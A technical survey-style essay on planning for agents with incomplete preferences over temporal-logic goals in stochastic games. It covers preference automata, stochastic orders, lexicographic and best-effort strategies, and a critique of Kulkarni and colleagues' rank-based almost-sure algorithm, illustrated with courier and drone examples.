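- only parcel 2 delivered
- both delivered
- captured

The state "both delivered" is at the top and the two single deliveries are in the middle. "Nothing delivered" and "captured" share the bottom, because a trace that ends in either satisfies only "anything else". A courier that could no longer deliver anything would therefore have no reason to avoid capture. The principal can fix this, again without adding states, by splitting "anything else" into "nothing delivered, no capture" and "captured", and ranking the first above the second.

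The principal also has to rank "none of the above", the formula that step 1 adds. If it stays incomparable with everything else, no outcome is better than achieving nothing, so a courier that never leaves the depot could not have done better under this ranking.

The automaton state alone determines where a state of the product game ranks. The courier's game has 12 states and its automaton has 5, so the product game has at most 60. Comparing two plays now means comparing the product states in which they end.

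### How large the automaton gets

The doubly exponential worst case applies to each formula's automaton. Running n automata in parallel, each with m states, can produce up to mⁿ tuples. Simple goals need far fewer states. "Eventually" needs only two, so ten such goals give at most 1,024 tuples, although twenty can give about a million. Step 6 also compares the states in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of states.

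Many tuples never occur. In the courier example, only five of the 135 do. The four formulas for the garden produce an automaton with six states. Rahmani and colleagues' model of the garden, which includes the weather, a roaming bird and the robot's battery, has 10,460 states. Its product with the automaton has 36,649, which is 3.5 times as many, compared with a possible six times. Building the model and the product took about five seconds. Spot, a toolkit for temporal logic and automata, also has an option to split a long formula at its outer "and", "or" and "not" operators, translate the parts separately and combine the resulting automata.

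The length of the list may limit the principal more than the size of the automaton does. If there are n incomparable "eventually" goals and every additional goal should make the outcome better, the list needs a formula for each combination of two or more goals. This adds 2ⁿ − n − 1 formulas (4 for three goals, 11 for four and 1,013 for ten). The automaton still has 2ⁿ states, but someone has to write or generate all those formulas and their comparisons. Weighting the goals, as Cao and colleagues do, makes such a list unnecessary, but it also makes every pair of outcomes comparable.

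### Learning the automaton from comparisons of traces

A principal can also bypass the most-preferred rule by comparing traces directly. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025), the user sees two traces and says which is better, or that they are equally good or incomparable. For example, the robot bee might ask whether pollinating tulips and then daisies is better than pollinating daisies and then orchids. Roy and Huang's labels teach a program one goal at a time, whereas these comparisons reveal both the goals and their ranking. If the user says that "both parcels" is better than "only parcel 1", the learned automaton must rank them in that order.

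The program first arranges all the traces in a tree, where traces share a path until they differ. It then merges states of the tree to obtain a smaller automaton that still fits the answers. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no efficient method can find the smallest automaton for every set unless P = NP. The problem is at least as hard as the older problem of finding the smallest automaton that accepts certain traces and rejects others. The older problem can be written as a set of comparisons that ranks all accepted traces as equally good, all rejected traces as equally good, and every accepted trace above every rejected one.

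Rahmani and Fu's own algorithm is efficient, and it finds the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons form a "characteristic sample", a set rich enough to tell the automaton's states apart. Whether a set is rich enough depends on the automaton to be learned, so a principal cannot easily tell when they have answered enough questions.

### Reading two plays at once

A preference automaton reads one finite trace at a time. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2025) instead uses an automaton that reads two infinite plays side by side, one position from each at every step, and accepts if the player prefers the second play to the first. A preference relation on infinite plays is called ω-automatic if a deterministic parity automaton can recognise it this way. Because infinite plays have no last step, acceptance cannot depend on a final state. Each state of a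 parity automaton instead has a whole number, its priority, and the automaton accepts if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two targets. Play y is at least as good as play x if y visits every target that x visits. The automaton records which targets each play has visited, with four possibilities per play, so it has 16 states. The 9 states in which y has visited every target that x has visited have an even priority. Visiting both targets is strictly better than visiting one, while "only the first" and "only the second" are incomparable. A principal with two incomparable parcels would probably expect this ranking, and it needs no extra formula here.

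This relation sorts plays into four classes, so an automaton that reads one play at a time could also handle it. Reading two plays together makes a difference when there are infinitely many classes. "The sooner the courier arrives, the better" is such a preference, because each arrival time is a separate class. A preference automaton with k states can distinguish at most k classes, so the principal would have to settle for a finite list of deadlines. An automaton that reads both plays only has to detect in which one the courier arrives first. Bruyère and Raskin show that an automaton can process the two plays of an ω-automatic preorder separately if and only if the preorder has finitely many classes of equally good plays.

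Preferences can also depend on history. In one of Bruyère and colleagues' examples, a player prefers target B to target C only if the play has already visited target A. A ranking of LTLf formulas can also express this if it lists the plays that visited A as separate outcomes, but it cannot express a cycle. Suppose a principal judges routes by cost, speed and reliability, and prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of these. Route X can then beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X. An ω-automatic relation can represent this cycle directly, but a preorder with the same comparisons would have to make all three routes equally good.

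An agent choosing among these routes has no best option, so a principal may want to check for such problems before using an automaton. Transitivity fails exactly when there are three plays x, y and z such that the player prefers y to x and z to y, but not z to x. A program can run three copies of the automaton together, on the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z), and search for plays on which the first two copies accept and the third rejects. If the automaton has m states, the program searches at most m³ combinations of states, or 4,096 for the two-target example. Bruyère and Raskin prove that checking transitivity is NL-complete, so it takes polynomial time. The same holds for checking that a relation is reflexive or that it compares every two different plays. If the last check fails, the search can return two plays that the relation leaves incomparable, and the principal can decide whether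 that gap was intentional.

An ω-automatic relation cannot express every familiar preference. For example, it cannot in general compare plays by their long-run average reward. Bruyère and her co-authors also study turn-based games without chance, where a strategy for each player determines a single play. In the courier game, however, the same two strategies can lead to delivery on one occasion and capture on another, so a ranking of plays does not by itself determine which strategy is better.

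## Choosing what makes one strategy better than another

Against an opponent whose behavior is known, each of the courier's strategies yields a lottery, a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose the interceptor hurries to door 2 and stays there. The courier can ignore parcel 2, try once to reach door 2 and settle for parcel 1 if the move fails, or try twice:

| Strategy | Both parcels | Only parcel 1 | Captured |
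|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore parcel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Try door 2 once | 0.768 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Try door 2 twice | 0.896 | 0.04 | 0.064 |

The principal prefers both parcels to parcel 1 alone, and parcel 1 alone to capture. This ranking doesn't settle which row is best, because a higher chance of the best outcome comes with a higher chance of the worst. Someone has to choose a rule for comparing lotteries, which is a further preference, and an engineer may well choose it without asking the principal.

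### Worst outcomes and single probabilities

A cautious rule compares strategies by the worst outcome they allow. Under this rule, ignoring parcel 2 is best, because the other two strategies can end in capture. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) gives the main argument for the rule, which is that a strategy that wins against a fully hostile opponent wins against any opponent. The paper's objection is that often no such strategy exists. The rule also needs no probabilities, but it treats a 3% risk of capture the same as a 90% risk.

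Another rule is to choose one goal and maximise the probability of satisfying it. This takes probabilities into account and can compare any two strategies, but the best strategy depends on the goal. Trying twice is best for "both parcels", while ignoring parcel 2 is best for "parcel 1 without capture", which it achieves with probability 1, compared with 0.968 and 0.936 for the other two strategies. The rule also ignores every distinction except whether the chosen goal is satisfied, so a courier that maximises the chance of delivering both parcels has no reason to prefer delivering only one over being captured.

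The two rules can be combined by requiring a hard condition to hold on every possible play and having the agent maximise a probability among the strategies that meet it. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) studies this combination for agents with finite memory that do not randomise. A best strategy may not exist. Suppose the courier must stop on every play, even if every move fails. If it gives up on door 1 after n attempts, it arrives with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and allowing one more attempt always raises that probability.

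Yamauchi and Tei prove that, for a broad class of goals, asking for the best value is also computationally harder than asking for a stated target. If a target is out of reach, there is always a short proof of that, but if no strategy attains the best value, a short proof does not always exist unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. A principal therefore does better to state a target such as 99.9%, which five attempts at door 1 are enough to meet.

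### Strict priorities

Lexicographic priority ranks the goals by importance and compares strategies on the most important one first. Less important goals only break exact ties, as later letters do in a dictionary.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, apply this to robots that face random outcomes but no opponent. Among the strategies that complete a temporal-logic task with probability one, their planner minimises a list of expected costs in order of priority. Each cost is either the sum over all steps or the worst single step. The difference matters for safety because a route with one very dangerous crossing can have a lower total cost than a route with many slightly risky streets. With a worst-step cost, however, steps no worse than the worst so far add nothing, so the robot may circle forever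 without reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps.

Strict priority suits a principal for whom no gain on a lesser goal could make up for any loss on a greater one, which is true of few goals. If the courier's first priority is to avoid capture and its second is to deliver both parcels, it will ignore parcel 2, giving up a 76.8% chance of delivering both to avoid a 3.2% risk of capture. It would do the same if the risk were one in a billion. The method also needs a complete order of the goals, so the principal must compare every pair.

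### Comparing lotteries under an incomplete ranking

Pareto optimality does not require ranking the goals. A strategy is Pareto optimal if no other strategy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. For the goals "both parcels" and "no capture", all three strategies in the table are Pareto optimal. Trying door 2 twice and then going home instead of to door 1 would not be, because the courier would run the same risk of capture and never deliver both parcels.

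The goals can come from the principal's ranking of outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues do this with stochastic orders, which compare two lotteries by the probability each gives to certain sets of outcomes. A lottery is better if it gives every one of these sets at least as much probability as the other lottery does, and gives some set more. The three orders use different sets:

- The strong order uses every increasing set, meaning a set that, along with any outcome in it, contains all outcomes that are at least as good.
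- The weak order uses one set for each outcome x, containing the outcomes at least as good as x.
- The weak* order also uses one set for each outcome x, containing everything except x and the outcomes that x is at least as good as.

If the ranking is complete, the three orders agree. If it has gaps, they can contradict each other.

In the garden example, the owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes for the robot bee. In p1 it pollinates tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. In p2 it pollinates two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids. In p3 it pollinates only tulips, and in p4 only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Bob ranks p1 best and p4 worst and does not compare p2 with p3.

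Suppose strategy A gives p1 to p4 the probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and strategy B gives them (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1). The sums are as follows:

| Set of outcomes | A | B | Orders that use the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | strong, weak |
| p1 or p2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | strong, weak, weak* |
| p1 or p3 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | strong, weak, weak* |
| p1, p2 or p3 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 | strong, weak* |

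A is better under the weak order because it has a higher probability than B for p1 and the same probability for the other two sets. B is better under the weak* order because it is more likely to avoid p4. The strong order ranks neither above the other because it uses both of the sets on which they differ, and each strategy is better on one of them. They tie under the worst-case rule because both can end in p4.

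Rahmani and colleagues give a starker example for a ranking with the same structure. One lottery never gives the best outcome and gives the worst with probability 0.2, while the other gives the best with probability 0.3 and the worst with probability 0.5. The second lottery is better under the weak order, despite its higher chance of the worst outcome, but the first is better under the weak* order.

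Assigning values to the outcomes explains the disagreement. Let p1 have value 1, p4 have value 0, and p2 and p3 have values v₂ and v₃ between 0 and 1. The expected value of A minus that of B is then 0.1 × (1 − v₂ − v₃), so A has the higher expected value exactly when v₂ + v₃ < 1. For a ranking of this shape, one lottery is at least as good as another under the strong order when its expected value is at least as high for all possible v₂ and v₃. The weak order requires this only when v₂ + v₃ ≤ 1, and the weak* order only when v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1.

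An engineer who picks the weak order therefore assumes, without Bob having said so, that the two middle outcomes are worth, on average, no more than the midpoint between the best and the worst. The strong order doesn't require this assumption, but it leaves more pairs of strategies unranked. None of the three orders ranks any two of the courier's strategies in the first table.

### The garden case study

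Rahmani and colleagues prove that if the agent treats "end in this set" as a separate goal for each set, every Pareto optimal strategy is undominated under the corresponding order. Any planner that handles several goals can then be used to find an undominated strategy. There are usually too many Pareto optimal strategies to compute them all, so the researchers gave each set a weight and maximised the weighted sum of the probabilities of ending in each set, with different weights leading to different strategies.

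The bee's battery lasts 12 steps. The bee has to hide whenever a roaming bird enters its cell, and it cannot pollinate in the rain, which starts and stops at random. For each order, the researchers drew 1,000 weight vectors at random. As the theorem requires, none of the resulting strategies dominated another.

Under the weak order, with weights that add up to 1, choosing weights amounts to choosing v₂ and v₃. Outcome p1 belongs to all three sets, so it is always worth 1, while p2 and p3 are each worth the weight of the one set they belong to. Four of the published results look like this in those terms:

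| Worth of p2 | Worth of p3 | Chance of p1 | Chance of p2 | Chance of p3 | Chance of p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.591 | 0.011 |
| 0.223 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.208 | 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |

No weights raise the chance of p1 above about 0.24. Achieving p1 takes at least 12 steps, which uses the whole battery, so any delay from the bird or the rain rules it out. The weights do control the choice between p2 and p3, which Bob left uncompared. In the second row, p2 is worth slightly less and p3 is worth more than in the first, and the chance of p2 drops from 81% to 16%, though Bob's ranking supports both strategies equally well.

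When p2 and p3 are worth about the same, the bee heads for the tulips, seven steps from the start. Pollinating them secures p3 and still lets the bee try for p1, which it can no longer achieve if it starts with daisies or orchids.

Noise reverses this choice. In a second version of the garden, each move goes in the intended direction only 70% of the time. With equal weights under the weak order, the chance of p3 falls from 0.699 to 0.120 and that of p1 from 0.241 to 0.008, while the chance of p2 rises from 0.053 to 0.821. The other two orders give the same strategy as the weak order when moves are reliable, but favor p2 even more when they are not (0.931 under the strong order and 0.953 under weak*). Equal weights make p2 and p3 equally valuable, so the planner pursues whichever is easier to get. Using equal weights again treats "not compared" as "equally good", even though the automaton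 correctly leaves p2 and p3 uncompared.

### Several goals against an opponent

An opponent makes strategies harder to compare because each one now yields many lotteries, one for each strategy the opponent might use. With a single goal this is manageable, because stochastic games with one such goal are determined, meaning that the highest probability of success the agent can guarantee equals the lowest to which the opponent can limit it. It therefore doesn't matter who commits to a strategy first. With several goals the order can matter, because an opponent who sees the agent's strategy can choose which goal to attack.

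*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) gives an example of a game with two decisions. The agent either ends the game at "home" or passes the move to the opponent, who ends it at "east" or "west". Either player may randomise. The agent wins if the game ends at east with probability one, or if home and west each have positive probability.

Neither player has a winning strategy, because whoever commits first loses. If the agent always passes, the opponent responds by sometimes picking west, so east is not certain and home is impossible. If the agent sometimes picks home, the opponent responds by always picking east, so east is again not certain and west is impossible. If the opponent commits first, the agent can answer "always east" by always passing, and "sometimes west" by sometimes picking home.

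A principal may face a gap between what the agent can guarantee and what the opponent can prevent. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) describes this gap with two sets of achievable probability vectors, one for an agent that commits first and one for an agent that may respond to the opponent's strategy. The sets are the same when the agent has one goal, but the second can be larger when it has several. A courier that has to fix its strategy before leaving the depot can rely only on the first set.

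Graf and colleagues identify where difficulties begin for qualitative goals, which require reaching a set of states, or never leaving one, with either probability one or a probability above zero.

| Form of the principal's demand | Determined? | Difficulty of deciding whether the agent can win |
|---|---|---|
| Only "and", or only "or", with both kinds of probability | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "And" and "or" mixed, with only one kind of probability | yes | PSPACE-complete |
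| "And" and "or" mixed, with both kinds of probability | no | NEXPTIME-hard |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. NEXPTIME-hard problems are at least as hard, and no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. The problem in the bottom row is NEXPTIME-complete, and so solvable, if the demand contains no clause of the form "stay in these states with a probability above zero". If it does contain one, nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve the problem.

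Many practical demands fall in the top row. For example, "Deliver parcel 1 with probability one, and keep some chance of delivering parcel 2" uses only "and". In the courier game, the courier cannot meet this demand, because every early trip to door 2 carries some risk of capture before parcel 1 arrives, and the interceptor can block any late trip.

Exact probabilities are harder still. When an agent faces only chance, algorithms can handle any "and/or" combination of probability thresholds on temporal-logic goals. Graf and colleagues report that, against an opponent, researchers can approximate the achievable probabilities for several reachability goals joined by "and", but that the general problem with expected rewards is undecidable if the players may not randomise and open if they may. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (2016) gives an exponential-time algorithm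 for the best trade-offs, but it works only if the game is determined. The stochastic orders turn even Bob's four outcomes into three or four probability goals, so using them against an opponent raises the same difficulties. Kulkarni and colleagues' whole-number rank avoids these difficulties but discards the probabilities.

### Priorities against an opponent

Strict priorities are an exception. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies turn-based games in which each goal is to reach or avoid certain states. They prove that these games are determined when the goals are strictly ordered. The agent also has a best strategy that doesn't randomise and has to remember only which goals it has already met or violated.

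The algorithm solves the game for the most important goal, deletes every move that is not optimal for it, and continues with the next goal in the smaller game. A naive version of this procedure can sacrifice the first goal for the second. Suppose the courier's first priority is to deliver parcel 1 and its second is to stay out of the rain. Waiting at the depot never lowers the chance of delivering parcel 1, because the courier can always leave later, so the algorithm keeps that move. Waiting forever is then optimal for the second goal, and the courier never delivers the parcel.

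Chatterjee and colleagues require that a strategy first reach, with probability one, a state where it has either met the important goal or can no longer meet it. Among the strategies that do this, the algorithm picks the one that gives the best chance of meeting the next goal.

Meeting a less important goal first can also be best. In one example, the opponent can trap the agent at the more important target, so the agent has to visit the other target first.

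Deciding whether the agent can achieve given probabilities is in NP ∩ coNP when the number of goals is fixed, which matches the best known bound for a single goal, and is PSPACE-hard when the number is unlimited. The largest test was a game with 1.4 million states, in which an intruder had to avoid an observer, then leave the grid, then find a valuable item. Solving it took 281 seconds, compared with 172 seconds for solving the three goals separately.

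Another test case shows the risk of taking priorities literally. A self-driving car first minimises the probability of an accident and then maximises the probability of reaching its destination. If parking were always possible and driving always carried some risk, the best strategy under these priorities would be to never set off.

### Tasks that nobody can guarantee

In some games, the opponent can prevent the agent from completing its task whatever the agent does. *Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) describes a robot that has to move a box while a person sharing the workspace can always interfere. No strategy is guaranteed to succeed, so a planner that accepts only guaranteed strategies returns nothing. The robot should still try, because the person may not intend to interfere.

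An agent can use admissibility to choose between strategies. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent strategy and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. This definition resembles Pareto optimality, with the opponent's possible strategies in place of the goals.

The courier has no guaranteed way of delivering parcel 2, but it can still rule out bad strategies. Suppose its only goal is to deliver parcel 2 without being captured, it stops once it has delivered, and the interceptor sees only positions. Waiting a step at the start is dominated, because setting out at once either delivers the parcel or leaves the courier where waiting would have left it. Against an interceptor that hurries, setting out at once succeeds with probability 0.96, compared with 0.8 for waiting.

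The same reasoning can lead to rash moves. Suppose the courier is still at the depot when the interceptor is one step from door 2. Setting out succeeds only if the interceptor hesitates, and otherwise probably ends in capture. Setting out still dominates staying, because staying can succeed only if the interceptor hesitates for longer, and capture counts as no worse than an undelivered parcel under the goal. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) also found that admissible strategies can be too optimistic. They suit a task where failures are about equally bad and the opponent may be indifferent or helpful. If some failures are much worse than others, the specification has to include that difference.

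Muvvala and Lahijanian add some caution. Their "admissibly rational" robot follows three rules:

1. Where it can guarantee the task, it does so, while leaving room for the person to help.
2. Where it cannot, it avoids any move that would let the person make the task impossible, and keeps a path to success open.
3. Where it cannot ensure even that, it plans for the worst case, but assumes that the person will not always make the worst possible move.

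Such a strategy always exists, and their algorithm finds one in polynomial time. In their example of a robot building an arch, one admissible opening move does not guarantee that the arch will remain possible, and the rules select a different opening that does.

Brenguier and colleagues use admissibility differently, assuming that the other players also avoid dominated strategies. This narrows down what the agent has to prepare for, but it requires knowing what the other players want, and a courier may know little about the interceptor.

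In work on LTLf goals, a strategy is called "best-effort" if no other strategy dominates it. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) applies such strategies to goals arranged in tiers. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) argues for them because one always exists and, if the agent can enforce the goal, every best-effort strategy enforces it. For goals that are simply met or not met, the principal therefore loses no guarantee by asking for best effort. When costs also count, a strategy can guarantee the task and still be dominated, according to *Beyond Winning Strategies*, so the agent needs a strategy that is both winning and admissible.

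Dominance also helps when the probabilities are uncertain. *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that knows which events are possible at each step but not how likely they are. It proves that a best-effort strategy exists for practically any goal, and that for temporal-logic goals finding one is no harder than finding an optimal strategy with known probabilities. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* adds that, in the finite models it covers, a suitable best-effort strategy remains best-effort when the probabilities change, provided the same events remain possible. With such a strategy, the courier's engineer could be wrong about the failure rate of 0.2 and not have to replan. The bee's engineer would not be protected when moves that never failed begin to fail, because that makes new events possible.

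## Computing a strategy that holds against every opponent

Kulkarni and colleagues look for the best result that the agent can guarantee, whereas a best-effort strategy guarantees nothing when the opponent can block the goal. Their method gives every outcome a whole-number rank and finds the lowest rank that the agent can secure with probability one.

### From a ranking to ranks

The states of the product game inherit the principal's ranking from the automaton. States to which the principal strictly prefers no other state have rank 0. Remove them, and the undominated states among those left have rank 1. Repeating this until no states remain gives every state exactly one rank. In symbols, let V be the set of product states, and let Max(U) be the states in U to which no state in U is strictly preferred. Then:

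Z₀ = Max(V), and Zₖ₊₁ = Max(V \ (Z₀ ∪ … ∪ Zₖ))

A state in Zₖ has rank k, so low ranks are good. (The 2024 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues prints "at least as good" in the definition of Max where it needs "strictly better". Every state is at least as good as itself, so the printed version would leave Max empty.)

Suppose the courier's principal uses the repaired ranking, in which an empty-handed but free courier is better than a captured one:

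| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| Both parcels delivered | 0 |
| Only parcel 1 delivered | 1 |
| Only parcel 2 delivered | 1 |
| Nothing delivered, no capture | 2 |
| Captured | 3 |

If one outcome is strictly better than another, it has a lower rank. Two outcomes with the same rank are either equally good or incomparable, and the rank alone does not determine which.

### Finding the best guaranteed rank

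The main loop is short:

1. Start with k = 0.
2. Let Yₖ be the set of product states with rank k or lower.
3. Compute all states from which the agent can reach Yₖ with probability one, whatever the opponent does.
4. If the starting state is among them, return k and the strategy. Otherwise, add one to k and go back to step 2.

The loop always ends, because Yₖ contains the starting state itself once k equals that state's rank.

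Step 3 uses the almost-sure winning algorithm of de Alfaro and colleagues. It begins with all states and all of the agent's moves, and removes those that could spoil a guarantee:

1. Find the trap, which is the largest set of non-target states where the opponent can hold the play. At each state in the trap, the opponent has a move that keeps the play inside whichever move the agent makes.
2. Delete the trap, along with every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding it.
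3. Delete every move of the agent that might lead out of the remaining states.
4. The agent now has fewer moves, so the opponent may be able to trap it in more places. Repeat from step 1 until nothing changes.

Outside a trap, no single move by the opponent blocks all of the agent's moves. An agent that chooses at random therefore always has some chance of making progress, so it eventually reaches the target with probability one. The final strategy picks uniformly at random among the moves that survive. It depends only on the current product state, and the expected number of steps to the target is finite.

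In the courier game, the loop first tries k = 0, where the target is "both parcels delivered". If the courier is still at the depot with nothing delivered when the interceptor is one step from door 2, the interceptor can prevent it from delivering both. Two failed moves at the start are enough to cause this, so the loop removes the starting state.

The loop then tries k = 1, where any delivery is enough. The only trap is capture. To avoid it, the algorithm deletes the move from the depot to door 2 whenever the interceptor is at the door or one step away. The courier can still go to door 1 from every depot state, so there are no further traps and the algorithm returns rank 1.

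The algorithm returns a rather odd strategy. At the start, three moves remain (stay, go to door 1, go to door 2), and the courier picks one at random. If the courier stops at its first delivery and the interceptor hurries, the courier delivers only parcel 1 with probability 0.61 and only parcel 2 with probability 0.39, so it never delivers both. The strategy meets the guarantee, but the algorithm does not optimize beyond it.

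### Cost, and a blind spot

The almost-sure computation takes time quadratic in the size of the game, measured as the number of combinations of a state, a pair of moves and a possible next state. The loop runs this computation at most once for each rank, so the total time is quadratic in the size of the product game and linear in the highest rank. Since each target set contains the previous one, a binary search over k would need fewer runs. For the turn-based games without chance in the 2024 paper, a simpler computation takes linear time per rank.

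The rank method needs little memory compared with methods that keep the principal's goals separate, because it tracks only the automaton's state and the game's. Graf and colleagues show that if an agent with several qualitative goals can win, it can do so with a strategy that uses exponential memory.

The loop can, however, drop a whole rank because of an arbitrarily small risk. In the snowball game, a player hiding behind a hill can get home with probability as close to one as they like, but never exactly one. If the player ranks being home first, staying behind the hill second and getting hit last, the test fails at k = 0. It passes at k = 1 because the player has already reached the target and can stay behind the hill for good.

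De Alfaro and colleagues also give a quadratic-time algorithm for this limit-sure kind of winning. With that algorithm, step 3 would find rank 0 here. The principal would then have to choose how much risk to accept. Less risk can mean a longer wait, because the expected time to reach the target has no bound. This problem does not arise when the players take turns, because almost-sure and limit-sure winning then coincide.

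### The drone experiment

Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the method with two drones on a five-by-five grid. Drone A must collect three parcels and deliver each to its own destination within ten rounds, while Drone B tries to stop it. Each move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in an adjacent valid cell. Some cells are no-go zones, and drones in the same cell can attack each other.

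Four formulas describe A's goals, where o is a fact that must never become true:

- φ₁ = F d1 ∧ G ¬o (deliver parcel 1)
- φ₂ = F d2 ∧ G ¬o (deliver parcel 2)
- φ₃ = F d3 ∧ G ¬o (deliver parcel 3)
- φ₄ = F d2 ∧ F d3 ∧ G ¬o (deliver parcels 2 and 3)

A prefers each of φ₁ and φ₄ to both φ₂ and φ₃, but does not compare φ₁ with φ₄ or φ₂ with φ₃. The researchers also assume that delivering at least one parcel is better than delivering none. B's preferences are the reverse of A's.

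If B starts at cell (3, 0), a single pass through the ranks is enough to find the best rank A can guarantee from every cell in the grid, because step 3 of the loop finds every state from which A can win. From cells (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 2), that rank is 3, which means no deliveries. At (0, 1), for example, B can reach all three pick-up points before A, and A cannot enter a cell that B occupies without risking an attack. A should start in a cell where B cannot keep it from the parcels, because from there A can guarantee rank 0.

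The number 3 is itself informative. One would expect three layers from these preferences: the good deliveries, the lesser deliveries and no delivery, with ranks 0, 1 and 2. Applying the six-step construction of the preference automaton gives four:

| Parcels delivered, with o never true | Most preferred formulas | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1, or 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | φ₁ | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | φ₄ | 0 |
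| All three | φ₁ and φ₄ | 1 |
| Only 2 | φ₂ | 2 |
| Only 3 | φ₃ | 2 |
| None | none of the four | 3 |

Delivering all three parcels ranks worse than delivering parcel 1 alone. The same quirk made "one parcel" better than "both" when the courier's principal left the two deliveries uncompared. The published rank of 3 for no deliveries fits this calculation. If all three deliveries together had rank 0, no deliveries would have rank 2. A drone following these ranks that had already delivered parcels 1 and 2 would have a reason to leave parcel 3 undelivered. Adding the formula φ₁ ∧ φ₄ and ranking it above both φ₁ and φ₄ would fix this.

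The ten-round limit is also hard to reconcile with the noise. If every play ends by a fixed round, an event has probability one only if it happens on every possible play. An almost-sure guarantee has to cover even the plays where ten moves in a row go astray, which happens with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If stray moves can carry the drone back and forth between empty cells, no strategy can guarantee a delivery in ten rounds. The reported zeros therefore probably come from a game without the limit or with milder noise.

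The experiment shows that the method can produce a usable answer to a design question. It is weak evidence for anything more, because it covers one map and one starting cell for B, includes no rival method, and uses preferences that the researchers wrote themselves. The results for the starting cells they discuss also don't depend on the preferences being incomplete. From those cells, A can guarantee either a top outcome or nothing, and the simple goal "deliver at least one parcel" would separate the same good and bad cells.

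### Safe or risky

Kulkarni and colleagues look for strategies they call "non-dominated almost-sure winning". They compare strategies by the worst rank that has a positive probability when the agent and the opponent each follow a given strategy. As printed, their definition requires that no alternative strategy gives a better worst rank against even one opponent strategy. The algorithm does not guarantee this, and in some games no strategy can meet the requirement.

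Suppose the agent chooses between "safe", which ends the game with outcome b, and "risky", after which the opponent chooses between a and c. The agent prefers a to b and b to c, so a, b and c have ranks 0, 1 and 2.

| Agent's choice | Opponent would pick a | Opponent would pick c |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b (rank 1) | b (rank 1) |
| Risky | a (rank 0) | c (rank 2) |

The algorithm returns "safe" because it can guarantee rank 1 but not rank 0, since the opponent may pick c. However, "safe" does not meet the definition, because "risky" beats it against an opponent who would pick a. "Risky" also fails, because "safe" beats it against an opponent who would pick c. Choosing between them by coin toss fails as well, because its worst rank is 1 against the first opponent, where "risky" does better, and 2 against the second, where "safe" does better.

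The definition is too strong even here, with complete preferences and no chance events. Ranks are whole numbers, so a strategy that no alternative ever beats must do at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant. Admissibility is a much weaker requirement and closer to what "non-dominated" suggests. Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017), in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games*, point out that every dominant strategy is admissible but dominant strategies need not exist.

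The 2024 paper has a definition that fits the algorithm. It takes each strategy's worst rank over all opponents and requires that no other strategy have a better one. "Safe" meets this definition because its worst rank is 1, while that of "risky" is 2. The researchers warn in that paper that another strategy may do better against a particular opponent. Extending the definition to stochastic games by adding "with probability one" would repair the 2025 paper's central claim. The change also matters for that paper's theorem that two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because under its current definition such strategies may not exist.

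No correction seems to have appeared. The paper's AAAI record lists none, and dblp's bibliography of the first author, Abhishek Ninad Kulkarni, had no corrected or extended version as of June 2025. Bruyère and colleagues, who briefly cite this line of work in 2026, do not mention a correction either.

### What the guarantee needs

The worst-case guarantee still holds despite the counterexample. If the loop returns k, the agent can reach rank k or better with probability one, but it cannot guarantee rank k − 1 or better, because the test for k − 1 failed. The guarantee is about where the play ends, whereas the almost-sure algorithm ensures only that the play reaches a target state. Reaching a target state is enough if the agent may end the play as soon as it gets there.

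A courier that has just delivered parcel 2 has reached rank 1. If the play must continue, the interceptor may capture the courier, which has rank 3. De Alfaro and colleagues assume that the play never leaves the target after entering it. This is harmless in their setting because a single visit counts as a win. When endings are ranked, the same assumption lets the agent stop at the target, which the real task may not allow.

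If the task runs for a fixed number of rounds, the engineer can add a round counter to the state and count only final-round states as targets. This makes the computation correct but the game larger. The opponent must also be unable to end the play early. An interceptor that could stop the game at the first step would prevent the courier from delivering anything.

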